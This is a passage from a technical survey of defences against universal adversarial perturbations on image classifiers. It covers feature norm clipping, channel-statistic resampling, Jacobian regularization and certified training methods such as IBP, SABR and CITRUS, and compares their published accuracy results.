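| | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the patch's vector | 110 | 22 |
| "Dog" part of the average | 9 | 9 |
| "Toaster" part of the average | 11 | 2.2 |
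| Predicted label | toaster | dog |

### Results against patches

Yu and colleagues computed every patch with full access to the defended network, including the clipping layers. The ImageNet patches targeted the class "toaster" and could contain any pixel values, so no bound ε applies. The table gives results for LaVAN with α = 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
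|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% → 73.3% | 0.3% → 59.5% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 77.9% → 74.3% | 0.3% → 59.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.6% → 65.5% | 4.8% → 48.9% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% → 92.7% | 27.2% → 54.9% |

These results are strong for a layer with no learned parameters. By comparison, a filter that smooths sharp local changes in the image before classification left ResNet-50 with 0.6% accuracy under the same kind of informed attack. Clipping also works well with adversarial training on patches. On CIFAR-10, adding clipping to an adversarially trained network raised its accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 67.3%, with a clean accuracy of 91.9%.

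Clipping limits the patch's influence but does not eliminate it. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a picture of chocolate sauce had such weak features of its own that the shortened patch vectors still determined the label.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor method, feature norm suppressing. The code that jschenthu released as *FNS* contains three variants. One uses α = 1.1 on ImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, the same values as the 2021 method, and appears to be ordinary clipping. Judging by their script names and settings, the other two replace the flat limit with an exponential or a Gaussian curve, so a vector far above the average could become shorter than one just above it. In the example above, such a curve would push the patch's vector below 22. The code also extends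 the defence to object detection, with patches covering 8% of the image.

### Why a faint pattern can escape clipping

A universal perturbation that covers the whole image can succeed without producing unusually long feature vectors, because the condition for a successful attack depends only on the total change over all positions. If the change is spread evenly over 49 positions, it only has to be 0.71 times the normal length of a feature vector at each one.

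In the ten-position example, suppose instead that a faint pattern leaves the "dog" part of every vector at 10 and adds a "toaster" part of 11. Every vector then has length √(10² + 11²) ≈ 14.9, and so does the average, so the limit is 16.4 and the layer clips nothing. The averaged vector has a "dog" part of 10 and a "toaster" part of 11, and the network classifies the image as "toaster". The pattern adds as much "toaster" to the average as the patch did, but spreads it evenly across the positions.

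The clipping layer compares each vector only with others in the same image, so it cannot detect a change that affects them all equally. Capping the vectors at a fixed length would not solve this either, because a pattern can turn a vector towards another class without making it longer.

Yu and colleagues state that the very long vectors occur only with localised perturbations, and one of their experiments suggests that accuracy under attack falls as a patch spreads out. When they stretched the 5% patch while keeping its area constant, accuracy fell from 58.3% for a square patch to 55.4% for one four times as wide as it was high, which spanned over 44% of the image's width. The drop is small, but a full-image pattern is far more spread out. Sun and colleagues used full-image patterns in their 2025 comparison, and targeted attacks still succeeded more than half the time against clipping.

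### Resampling the statistics of each channel

A pattern that covers the whole image may be easier to detect in each channel's average over all positions. If the pattern makes a filter respond slightly more everywhere, no single position stands out, but the channel's average rises.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, built a defence on such shifts. They argue from theory that adversarial attacks change the distributions of two statistics, each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the spread of its activations. Their module replaces both with randomly drawn values, μ′ and σ′. In general, a layer can give a channel new statistics by standardising each activation a and rescaling it:

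a′ = σ′ · (a − μ)/σ + μ′

If an attack moves a channel's activations from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6), and the layer draws a mean of 2.1 and leaves the spread unchanged, the result is (1.1, 2.1, 3.1). This preserves the relative pattern across positions and removes most of the shift. The random draws also train the network not to depend on exact values of the mean and spread.

The paper calls the shift a "universal phenomenon", meaning that it occurs with adversarial attacks in general. Its main experiments use only image-specific attacks, not universal perturbations. The module improved robustness, but its gains were small under AutoAttack, so part of the improvement against other attacks may occur because the network's randomness makes those attacks less effective.

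A universal perturbation probably shifts a channel's mean in a similar direction for most images. Replacing the channel's statistics with ones stored from clean training images would help correct this, but statistics estimated from a batch in which every image carries the perturbation would include the shift. Replacing statistics also cannot remove a perturbation that changes where a filter responds but leaves the channel's mean and spread the same.

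### What each method requires

| Method | Added layers | Extra training | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation rectifying network | A network before the classifier, and a detector | At least 5 passes over 200,000 image crops | A full pass through the added network |
| Selective feature regeneration | Up to six units of four layers | 4 passes over ImageNet, more to resist informed attackers | A pass through each unit |
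| Feature norm clipping | One after each block, with no weights | None, apart from updating normalisation statistics | About 5% more computation on ResNet-50 |
| Resampling channel statistics | A module with random draws | Optional fine-tuning or training with the module | New means and spreads for the chosen channels |

The PRN probably requires the most computation, because it works at full image resolution. If its five blocks use 3×3 filters and 64 channels throughout, it needs about 19 billion multiplications for a 224×224-pixel image. GoogLeNet needs about 1.5 billion, so the defence would take more than ten times as much computation as the classifier it protects. The detector does not reduce this, since it needs the PRN's output for every image.

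Regeneration units process only half of the feature maps in a few layers. Borkar and colleagues limited their number partly to reduce computation at inference, but did not report inference times. Most of the computation happens before deployment, because the defender has to generate 25 universal perturbations and then more against the defended network.

Clipping is by far the easiest defence to add to an existing network. The defender inserts the clipping layers and runs the training images through the network once or more to update the averages used by batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. For a camera that might see a printed patch, the protection measured in 2021 justifies this small amount of work. Selective feature regeneration takes more work to prepare, but there is much better evidence that it protects against a faint pattern over the whole image.

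## Penalising the classifier's sensitivity to its input

A defender can also train the network to respond less to small changes in the input pixels, which limits how far a perturbation moves the classifier's outputs. During training, the defender measures the network's sensitivity at each clean image and adds a penalty for it to the loss. This method doesn't require perturbed images.

### The Jacobian

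The measure of sensitivity is the Jacobian J(x), a matrix with one row for each output of the network and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is a derivative, the rate at which one output changes as one pixel value changes. For a small perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

where f(x) is the list of logits. Suppose a classifier has two pixels and two classes, and its Jacobian has rows (2, −1) and (0, 3). Adding 0.1 to the first pixel and subtracting 0.1 from the second raises the first logit by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.3.

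The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the perturbation's size, so it becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows.

### Universal perturbations from singular vectors

The singular-vector attack mentioned in the first section uses the Jacobian to find the universal perturbation that most disturbs one hidden layer across many images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) stacked the layer's Jacobians for 64 images into one matrix A and searched for the δ, within the bound, that makes Aδ largest. This δ is the leading singular vector of A. The usual definition measures both δ and Aδ by Euclidean length, but they limited the largest change to any pixel and measured Aδ with a norm that gives most weight to the largest changes in activation.

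For an early layer of VGG-19, A would have almost 8 trillion entries and take up about 30 terabytes. The method never builds A, because automatic differentiation can compute products with A and its transpose directly. With the settings used in the main experiments, each step works as follows.

1. Compute Aδ, the predicted change in every activation on every image.
2. Raise each change to the ninth power, keeping its sign, so that the largest changes dominate.
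3. Multiply by the transpose of A, which shows in which direction each pixel should move.
4. Set every entry of δ to +1 or −1 according to that direction, and repeat.

Multiplying the final pattern by 10 gives a perturbation with ε = 10. On 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the best patterns changed 60% of labels on an undefended VGG-19, 52% on an undefended VGG-16 and 44% on an undefended ResNet50. With only 16 images in the stack, the method changed 56% of labels on VGG-19. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the approach to sparse patterns, which leave many pixels unchanged.

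Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested penalising the leading singular value during training, but left testing this to later work. Their measurements give the idea mixed support. On VGG-19, the layer that produced the most effective pattern had a leading singular value of 785, while a deeper layer with a value of 3,064 produced a weaker one, which changed 52% of labels. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so a large singular value does not by itself mean that a layer is easy to attack.

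### A bound for many images

Co, Martinez Rego and Lupu (2021), in *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the same stacking to defence, using the Jacobian of the logits instead of a hidden layer. Let J₁ to J_N be the Jacobians for N images, and S the matrix that stacks them. The squared length of Sδ is the sum of the squared movements of the individual outputs:

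‖Sδ‖² = ‖J₁δ‖² + … + ‖J_Nδ‖²

The largest singular value of S, written σ₁, is the most that S can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm ‖S‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is at least as large as σ₁. Therefore

‖Sδ‖ ≤ σ₁‖δ‖ ≤ ‖S‖_F‖δ‖, with ‖S‖_F² = ‖J₁‖_F² + … + ‖J_N‖_F²

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Reducing the Frobenius norm for each image lowers the bound for all of them together.

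The smaller bound, σ₁‖δ‖, also depends on whether the classifier is sensitive to the same perturbations on different images. With two images of two pixels each and a single output, each Jacobian has one row. Suppose δ = (a, b) has length 1. If both rows are (1, 0), both outputs move by a, so the stacked output moves by √(a² + a²), which has a maximum of √2 at δ = (1, 0). If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs move by a and b, so the stacked output moves by √(a² + b²) = 1 for every such δ.

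Suppose an output has to move by 0.8 before the label changes. In the first case, δ = (1, 0) fools the classifier on both images. In the second, no pattern of length 1 can fool it on more than one. More generally, if every image needs a movement of at least t, then under the approximation at most (σ₁‖δ‖/t)² images can change label. The Frobenius norm is √2 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

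The example depends on measuring δ by its Euclidean length. Under the more common limit on each pixel, with a bound of 1, δ = (1, 1) would move both outputs by 1 in either case. A single δ can then have its largest possible effect on both images unless they require opposite changes to the same pixel, as with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

The published derivation gives a looser bound because it expands ‖S‖_F² into products between the Jacobians of different images, which do not arise for a vertical stack. It bounds ‖S‖_F by the sum of the individual norms, ‖J₁‖_F + … + ‖J_N‖_F, which is valid but √N times too large for N images with equal norms.

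Co and colleagues also propose measuring agreement between two images' Jacobians by flattening each matrix into a vector and taking the cosine similarity. They report that this similarity correlates strongly with measured robustness. However, two images can share a perturbation even when the similarity is zero. If a change to the first pixel moves only the "cat" logit for one image and only the "dog" logit for the other, the two Jacobians have no position where both are non-zero, so their similarity is zero, but the same δ changes both outputs.

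### The training loss and its cost

For a batch of B images, the training loss is

mean classification loss + (λ/2) · (1/B) · (‖J₁‖_F² + … + ‖J_B‖_F²)

The penalty weight λ sets how much the defender values low sensitivity. Computing the norm exactly requires one backward pass for each class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced these passes with a random estimate:

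1. For each image, draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C classes.
2. Multiply the logits by the entries of v and add them up to get a single number.
3. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels. This gradient is vJ, a random mixture of the Jacobian's rows.
4. Use C · ‖vJ‖² as the estimate of ‖J‖_F², and compute its gradient with respect to the weights.

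The estimate is correct on average. If J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), its squared norm is 10. Drawing v = (1, 0) gives 2 × 9 = 18 and drawing v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 1 = 2, which average to 10. Errors for different images partly cancel within a batch. With 100 images per batch, training with one random vector per image produced a network almost identical to one trained with the exact norm. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already found that using a random projection instead of the full calculation did not reduce accuracy.

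Training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The second figure matches that of the original universal adversarial training.

On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues used λ = 0.01 and reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. But a smaller norm doesn't always mean a more robust classifier. Dividing every logit by ten also divides the Jacobian by ten, without changing any predicted label or decision boundary. Robustness depends on the size of the Jacobian relative to the margin, which is the gap between the highest logit and the next. The classification loss discourages this shrinking of the logits, because smaller logits make correct predictions less confident.

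A defender can also apply the penalty to a network that is already trained. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) did this in a second training phase, which improved robustness to image-specific attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding adversarial training improved robustness further.

### Results against universal perturbations

Co and colleagues tested the penalty in 2021 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes and 28×28-pixel images. They attacked a modernised LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with targeted and untargeted universal perturbations computed by stochastic gradient steps. They reported that the penalty made the classifier up to four times as robust while maintaining its accuracy on clean images.

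The paper also describes the result as up to a fourfold reduction in the attack's effectiveness, which need not mean a fourfold improvement in accuracy under attack. If attack success falls from 40% to 10%, the attack is a quarter as effective, but accuracy under attack rises only from about 60% to 90%.

In a follow-up, *Jacobian Ensembles Improve Robustness Trade-offs to Adversarial Attacks*, Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues (2022) ran a more demanding test on the same datasets and type of network, with penalty weights from 0 to 2. They ran the untargeted attack from 50 random starts and kept the strongest perturbation. The perturbation bounds were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 26 to 64 on the 0–255 scale. Their description implies that they computed new perturbations for each trained model, and so attacked the defended models directly.

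They also trained ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. The table gives the best model of each type, judged by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The last column averages over the four bounds.

| Dataset | Training | λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0 | 99.1% | 31.9% |
| MNIST | Penalty | 0.05 | 98.4% | 74.2% |
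| MNIST | Ensemble of 6 | 0 | 98.1% | 42.8% |
| MNIST | Penalty and ensemble of 3 | 0.50 | 97.8% | 82.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0 | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Penalty | 0.10 | 79.0% | 31.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ensemble of 9 | 0 | 91.2% | 12.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Penalty and ensemble of 9 | 0.05 | 83.9% | 43.2% |

On MNIST the penalty more than doubled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, which largely supports the earlier claim. On Fashion-MNIST it raised accuracy under attack by 19 points but lowered clean accuracy by almost 12, and the attack still caused errors on more than two thirds of the images. The large drop in clean accuracy is partly due to the selection rule, which weights robustness and clean accuracy equally. A defender who cares more about clean accuracy could choose a smaller λ, which would give less protection.

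Ensembles are meant to help because averaging makes the Jacobian smaller. If the entries of each network's Jacobian are independent random numbers with mean μ and variance s², averaging M networks reduces the expected square of each entry from μ² + s² to μ² + s²/M, so only the part that differs between networks shrinks. Universal perturbations often transfer between networks, which suggests that much of the sensitivity is common to all of them and does not average out. This would explain why, on Fashion-MNIST, nine networks without the penalty were barely more robust than one.

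With the penalty, the ensemble of nine was better than a single network on both measures, although it needs nine passes per image. *Understanding and mitigating universal adversarial perturbations for computer vision neural networks* (Co, 2022) concludes that the combination adds robustness without reducing predictive performance. That is roughly true for MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the best combination was 7 points below the ordinary network on clean images.

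### Where the bound stops helping

The penalty measures the slope only at the training images. A function that is flat within 0.1 of an image and then rises with a slope of 10 incurs no penalty there, but a step of 0.2 changes its output by 1. The perturbations in the tests were not small. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.15 moves it a Euclidean distance of 0.15 × 28 = 4.2. The gains on both datasets show that the lower sensitivity extends well beyond the training images, but the bound can't guarantee this.

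The penalty also does not match the attack. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, showed that a loss with a Jacobian penalty is an approximate upper bound on the loss under image-specific attack, and therefore under universal attack. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, their result uses the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries, while Co and colleagues penalised the Frobenius norm. Hoffman and colleagues give an inequality showing that, on MNIST, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √(784 × 10) ≈ 89 times the Frobenius norm.

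Like PGD training, the penalty also reduces weaknesses that a universal attacker cannot exploit. Because it adds up a squared norm for each image, it is the same for both pairs of rows in the example above, although only one pair gives a universal attacker an advantage. Some of the sensitivity it reduces probably helps the network tell a shirt from a coat. Khrulkov and Oseledets proposed penalising the leading singular value of a whole batch, which would come closer to targeting the sensitivity that images share. However, penalising each image separately also protects against image-specific attacks.

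### Larger datasets and networks

Later work applied similar penalties to much larger datasets, mostly penalising the gradient of the loss instead of the whole Jacobian. This gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so it takes only one backward pass to compute. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks trained adversarially were about 5% more robust but took more than twice as long to train. The paper also tested attacks that do not use gradients and found no sign that the penalty just hid the network's weaknesses from gradient-based attacks. A stronger penalty again lowered clean accuracy.

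By 2024 the method worked on a modern ImageNet classifier. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a Swin transformer trained with a gradient penalty kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4, compared with 56.12% for a leading adversarially trained model. The gradient-penalised model was slightly more accurate on clean images, and its training used 60% as much computation as adversarial training with three PGD steps.

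The choice of norm may also matter. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalised the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which measures the sensitivity of the most sensitive output. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, this gave a wide residual network better clean accuracy and robustness than the standard penalties, including the Frobenius norm.

The two ImageNet studies used image-specific attacks, and the direct evidence that a Jacobian penalty stops universal perturbations still appears to come only from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The transformer's 51.58% accuracy is also an estimate of the lowest accuracy it would keep against a universal perturbation at ε = 4, but not at the usual ε = 10. A direct test would require only running a universal attack on an existing network.

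## Certified training against universal perturbations

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe, because a better attack might succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. PGD, run for 200 steps from ten random starts at ε ≈ 26, found no perturbation that made the network misclassify an image of an eight. An exhaustive search found one within the same bound that made the network classify the eight as a two.

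A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the bound can cause more than a stated number of errors. It gives a lower limit on a network's accuracy under the worst perturbation, and an attack gives an upper limit. If an attack leaves 80% of images correct and a certificate guarantees 50%, the worst-case accuracy is between 50% and 80%.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every neuron that contains every value an allowed perturbation could produce. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The pixels x₁ and x₂ have the values 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The pixels then lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3], so their difference is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged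 and the neuron's output lies in [0.1, 0.5].

For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, IBP tracks the centre m and half-width h of each range:

m′ = Wm + b

h′ = |W|h

Here |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the new centre is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the new half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the same range. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class, no perturbation within the bound can change the label.

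The ranges are often much too wide because IBP ignores that neurons share inputs. If two neurons both compute x₁ − x₂ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP gives [−0.4, 0.4]. These errors multiply from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widened the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. For an ordinary network, the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything.

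Certified training therefore makes the network easier to verify. In IBP training, the loss uses the worst-case logits, which are the lowest value for the correct class and the highest for every other class. Gowal and colleagues found that the network adapts during training until the ranges become fairly tight. But narrow ranges require a network that responds weakly to its input, which lowers clean accuracy. In the 2022 comparison by Müller and colleagues, the IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 had a clean accuracy of 48.94%, and the proof covered 34.97% of test images.

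SABR trains on a small box instead of the full range of allowed perturbations. It runs PGD to find a harmful perturbation for the image, then applies IBP only to a box around it. The ranges IBP computes grow disproportionately as the box gets larger, so using a small box greatly reduces how much IBP overestimates them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP training.

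### Verifying several images together

These certificates cover each image separately. They hold against universal perturbations too, but may understate how well the network resists them.

Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel by up to 1 in either direction. The network misclassifies one image only if the change is above 0.5 and another only if it is below −0.5. A verifier that checks the images separately can't certify either. However, no single change fools the network on both, so it must classify at least one correctly. A verifier that applies the same change to both images can therefore certify 50% accuracy.

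*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) describes three verifiers that reason in this way. One, by Zeng and colleagues (2022), first certifies whatever it can image by image, then looks for perturbations common to the rest. It certified up to 12% more than separate checks did. RaVeN and RACoon, both from 2024 and co-written by Singh, give more precise results.

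Proving a limit for a whole test set at once is infeasible, so Xu and Singh used the verifier RACoon on sets of five images. For each set, RACoon computes a lower limit on the number of images that stay correctly classified under any one perturbation. The certified universal accuracy reported below is the average of these limits over the test set.

They also proved that this average can't exceed the accuracy under the worst universal perturbation for the whole test set. Suppose ten test images are split into two sets, and no pattern fools more than three images in one set or two in the other. A single pattern can then fool at most five of the ten, so accuracy is at least 50%. The true figure may be higher, because the average allows the attacker a different pattern for each set. If each set contains one image, the measure is ordinary image-specific certified accuracy.

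Certified accuracy can be noticeably higher when it is measured against universal rather than image-specific perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Müller and colleagues reported an image-specific certified accuracy of 35.13% for SABR, and Xu and Singh reported a universal certified accuracy of 41.57%. The clean accuracy is the same in both papers, so both results are probably for the same network. On TinyImageNet at ε = 1, certified accuracy rose only from 20.46% to 21.53%.

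### Perturbations common to k inputs

Xu and Singh's training method, CITRUS, targets perturbations that affect more than one image. They call a perturbation k-common if the network misclassifies at least k images when the attacker adds it to them. Let δ* be the universal perturbation with the highest mean loss, and let k* be the number of images it fools. They define

E(k) = average over x of [ max over k-common δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

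and prove that

universal risk ≤ E(k*) ≤ E(k* − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1)

The universal risk is the mean loss under δ*. Since δ* is k*-common, the worst k*-common perturbation for any image causes at least as much loss on that image as δ* does. Lowering k allows more perturbations, so the maximum can't fall. Even E(1) can't exceed the adversarial risk.

Suppose there are six images and three perturbations. Perturbation a fools the network on images 1 and 2, b on images 3 and 4, and c on image 5. None of the three fools it on image 6. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

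| Quantity | Perturbations allowed | Images fooled | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal risk | one for all images | 2 | 0.33 |
| E(2) | a or b, chosen for each image | 4 | 0.67 |
| E(1) | a, b or c, chosen for each image | 5 | 0.83 |

Minimising E(2) ignores the weakness on image 5, which no other image shares. E(k*), the tightest of these bounds, would be ideal, but finding k* requires finding the worst universal perturbation. Xu and Singh chose k = 2 because it leads to an efficient algorithm.

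### When the two-input loss is an upper bound

E(k) is an upper bound on the universal risk only if k is no larger than k*, so the two-input loss needs k* to be at least 2. Xu and Singh defend using this loss by pointing out that existing certified training never removes every image-specific perturbation, which means k* is at least 1. They add that if k* is exactly 1, the network probably has no perturbation that affects several images, so training has already succeeded.

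The condition is almost certain to hold over a whole dataset, because the count includes images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. A network with 63% clean accuracy already misclassifies 3,700 of 10,000 test images, and the worst universal perturbation is very unlikely to reduce that number to one.

But CITRUS applies the loss to batches of five images, where k* may easily be 0 or 1. If one perturbation fools the network only on the first image in a batch and another only on the second, the universal risk for that batch is 0.2, but the two-input loss does not bound it because no perturbation is 2-common. The argument that training has succeeded does not apply here either, since a pattern that fools one image in every batch of five fools 20% of the dataset.

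Random batches reduce the problem. In random batches of five images, a pattern that fools 20% of all images will fool at least two in about 26% of batches, while one that fools 5% will do so in only about 2%. The two-input loss therefore acts mostly on patterns that fool many images, as intended, although it is not a strict bound for every batch.

### Training on other images' perturbations

Finding every perturbation that fools the network on two images would take too much computation. For each image x, CITRUS instead considers perturbations that fool the network on any other image in the batch. A perturbation that fools the network on two images must fool it on at least one besides x, so this larger set includes every 2-common perturbation. The maximum loss over this set is therefore at least as high as the two-input loss.

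The published proof assumes that the loss is always higher on a misclassified image than on a correctly classified one. Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this with more than two classes, but the shorter argument above doesn't need the assumption.

One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of five images.
2. Run 20 PGD steps on each image to find a perturbation that raises its loss.
3. Add to each image the four perturbations computed for the other images, but not its own.
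4. Draw a small box around each of the resulting pictures, and use IBP to compute the worst-case loss within the box for the correct label.
5. Add up the losses from all 20 boxes and update the weights to lower the sum.

In step 2, PGD uses a bound of ε minus the box half-width, so that the boxes stay within ε. With ε = 8 and a half-width of 2, for example, PGD can change each pixel by at most 6, and the box around a change of 6 covers changes from 4 to 8.

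The number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size, so the batches have to be small. Training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 took 1,185 minutes on one graphics card, about five times as long as SABR on the same hardware. Training on TinyImageNet took almost 60 hours. In tests with batches of two to ten images, clean accuracy tended to fall as batch size increased, while certified accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off.

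### Why this costs less clean accuracy

An image-specific method trains the network on each image with the perturbation that harms that image most. A perturbation computed for a different image is often harmless, so the box around it adds little to the loss and hardly changes the weights. The box adds more to the loss when the two images share a weakness, which is the kind of weakness training needs to correct.

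In the last epoch of training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, Xu and Singh found that the loss from the box around an image's own perturbation was far larger than the loss from all the other images' boxes together. They then trained a network with the image's own box included, which CITRUS leaves out. Including it lowered clean accuracy from 63.12% to 50.24% and raised certified universal accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%. This is the best evidence for CITRUS, because the two networks differ only in that choice.

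### What is proved and what is approximated

The theorem that orders the bounds does not apply to the loss that CITRUS minimises. It requires the maximum over every perturbation that fools the network on another image. CITRUS runs PGD once for each image and covers only a small box around the result, so it may miss harmful perturbations elsewhere. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the finished network is robust. Müller and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in SABR, whose loss is generally not a sound upper bound either.

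The guarantee comes from the verifier, RACoon, which checks the final weights, so it holds however the defender trained them. Poor approximations in training will lower the network's certified accuracy, but the certificate will still be valid.

The verifier is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove that a robust classifier is robust. The proof also covers only the test images, so accuracy on new images is a statistical estimate, as it is for any classifier.

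### Certified universal accuracy

Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with three image-specific methods, IBP, SABR and TAPS. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. The networks were convolutional, and most had seven layers. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified universal accuracy.

| Dataset and bound | IBP | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε ≈ 26 | 98.84% / 98.12% | 99.23% / 98.37% | 99.19% / 98.65% | 99.27% / 98.41% |
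| MNIST, ε ≈ 77 | 97.67% / 94.76% | 98.75% / 95.37% | 98.53% / 95.24% | 99.04% / 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 66.84% / 59.41% | 79.24% / 65.38% | 79.76% / 66.62% | 83.45% / 66.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 48.94% / 39.05% | 52.38% / 41.57% | 52.82% / 40.90% | 63.12% / 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1 | 25.92% / 18.50% | 28.85% / 21.53% | 28.98% / 24.71% | 35.62% / 26.27% |

CITRUS mainly improved clean accuracy, which was the highest in every row, while its certified accuracy was close to that of the best older method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, its clean accuracy was 10.3 points higher than that of TAPS, and its certified accuracy was 1.7 points lower than that of SABR.

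Part of CITRUS's gain may come from a stronger attack during training, since it used 20 PGD steps and SABR used eight. The comparison also relies on published results for the older methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that many such results came from poorly chosen settings. With better settings on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, SABR gained more than a point in both clean and image-specific certified accuracy. These gains are smaller than CITRUS's 10-point advantage at ε = 8, but larger than its 0.4-point lead in certified accuracy at ε = 2. They also found that choosing settings on the test set, a common practice in this field, inflates the results.

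### Comparison with universal adversarial training

The introduction to the CITRUS paper states that the method has a certified universal accuracy of 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for universal adversarial training. The first figure is a mistake, since 35.62% is the clean accuracy on TinyImageNet. The results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 give the correct comparison:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified universal accuracy |
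|---|---|---|
| PGD, one perturbation per image | 87.25% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.28% | 0.87% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.91% | 1.51% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |

A certified accuracy of 1.51% is only a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack. In tests by Benz and colleagues, a wide network with class-wise universal training kept 94.8% accuracy under a universal attack at the same perturbation bound. Its accuracy under the worst possible perturbation could be anywhere between the two figures, because the verifier can prove almost nothing about a network that was not trained for verification. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the same difficulty with image-specific certificates. One of its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8, but a strong verifier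 could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

CITRUS therefore has about 32 points lower clean accuracy than class-wise training, but it provides a proven minimum accuracy under universal perturbations. It would be more accurate under attack only if an undiscovered universal perturbation reduced the class-wise network's accuracy from 94.8% to below the accuracy CITRUS retains. Xu and Singh did not attack their own networks, so how far CITRUS's accuracy under attack exceeds the certified 39.88% is unknown. The certificate is most useful when a defender must guarantee a minimum accuracy and can tolerate many errors on ordinary images.

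### Newer image-specific certificates

CITRUS may still be the only certified training method designed for universal perturbations, but image-specific methods have continued to improve. AD-CERT (Melis et al., 2026) combines the IBP loss with a term that trains the network to give the same predictions on perturbed images as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean ones. SortNet (2022) uses an architecture whose outputs can never change by more than the largest change to any pixel.

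| Dataset and bound | CITRUS, universal | AD-CERT, image-specific | SortNet, image-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 83.45% / 66.98% | 79.21% / 65.08% | 67.72% / 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 63.12% / 39.88% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1 | 35.62% / 26.27% | 40.06% / 28.19% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

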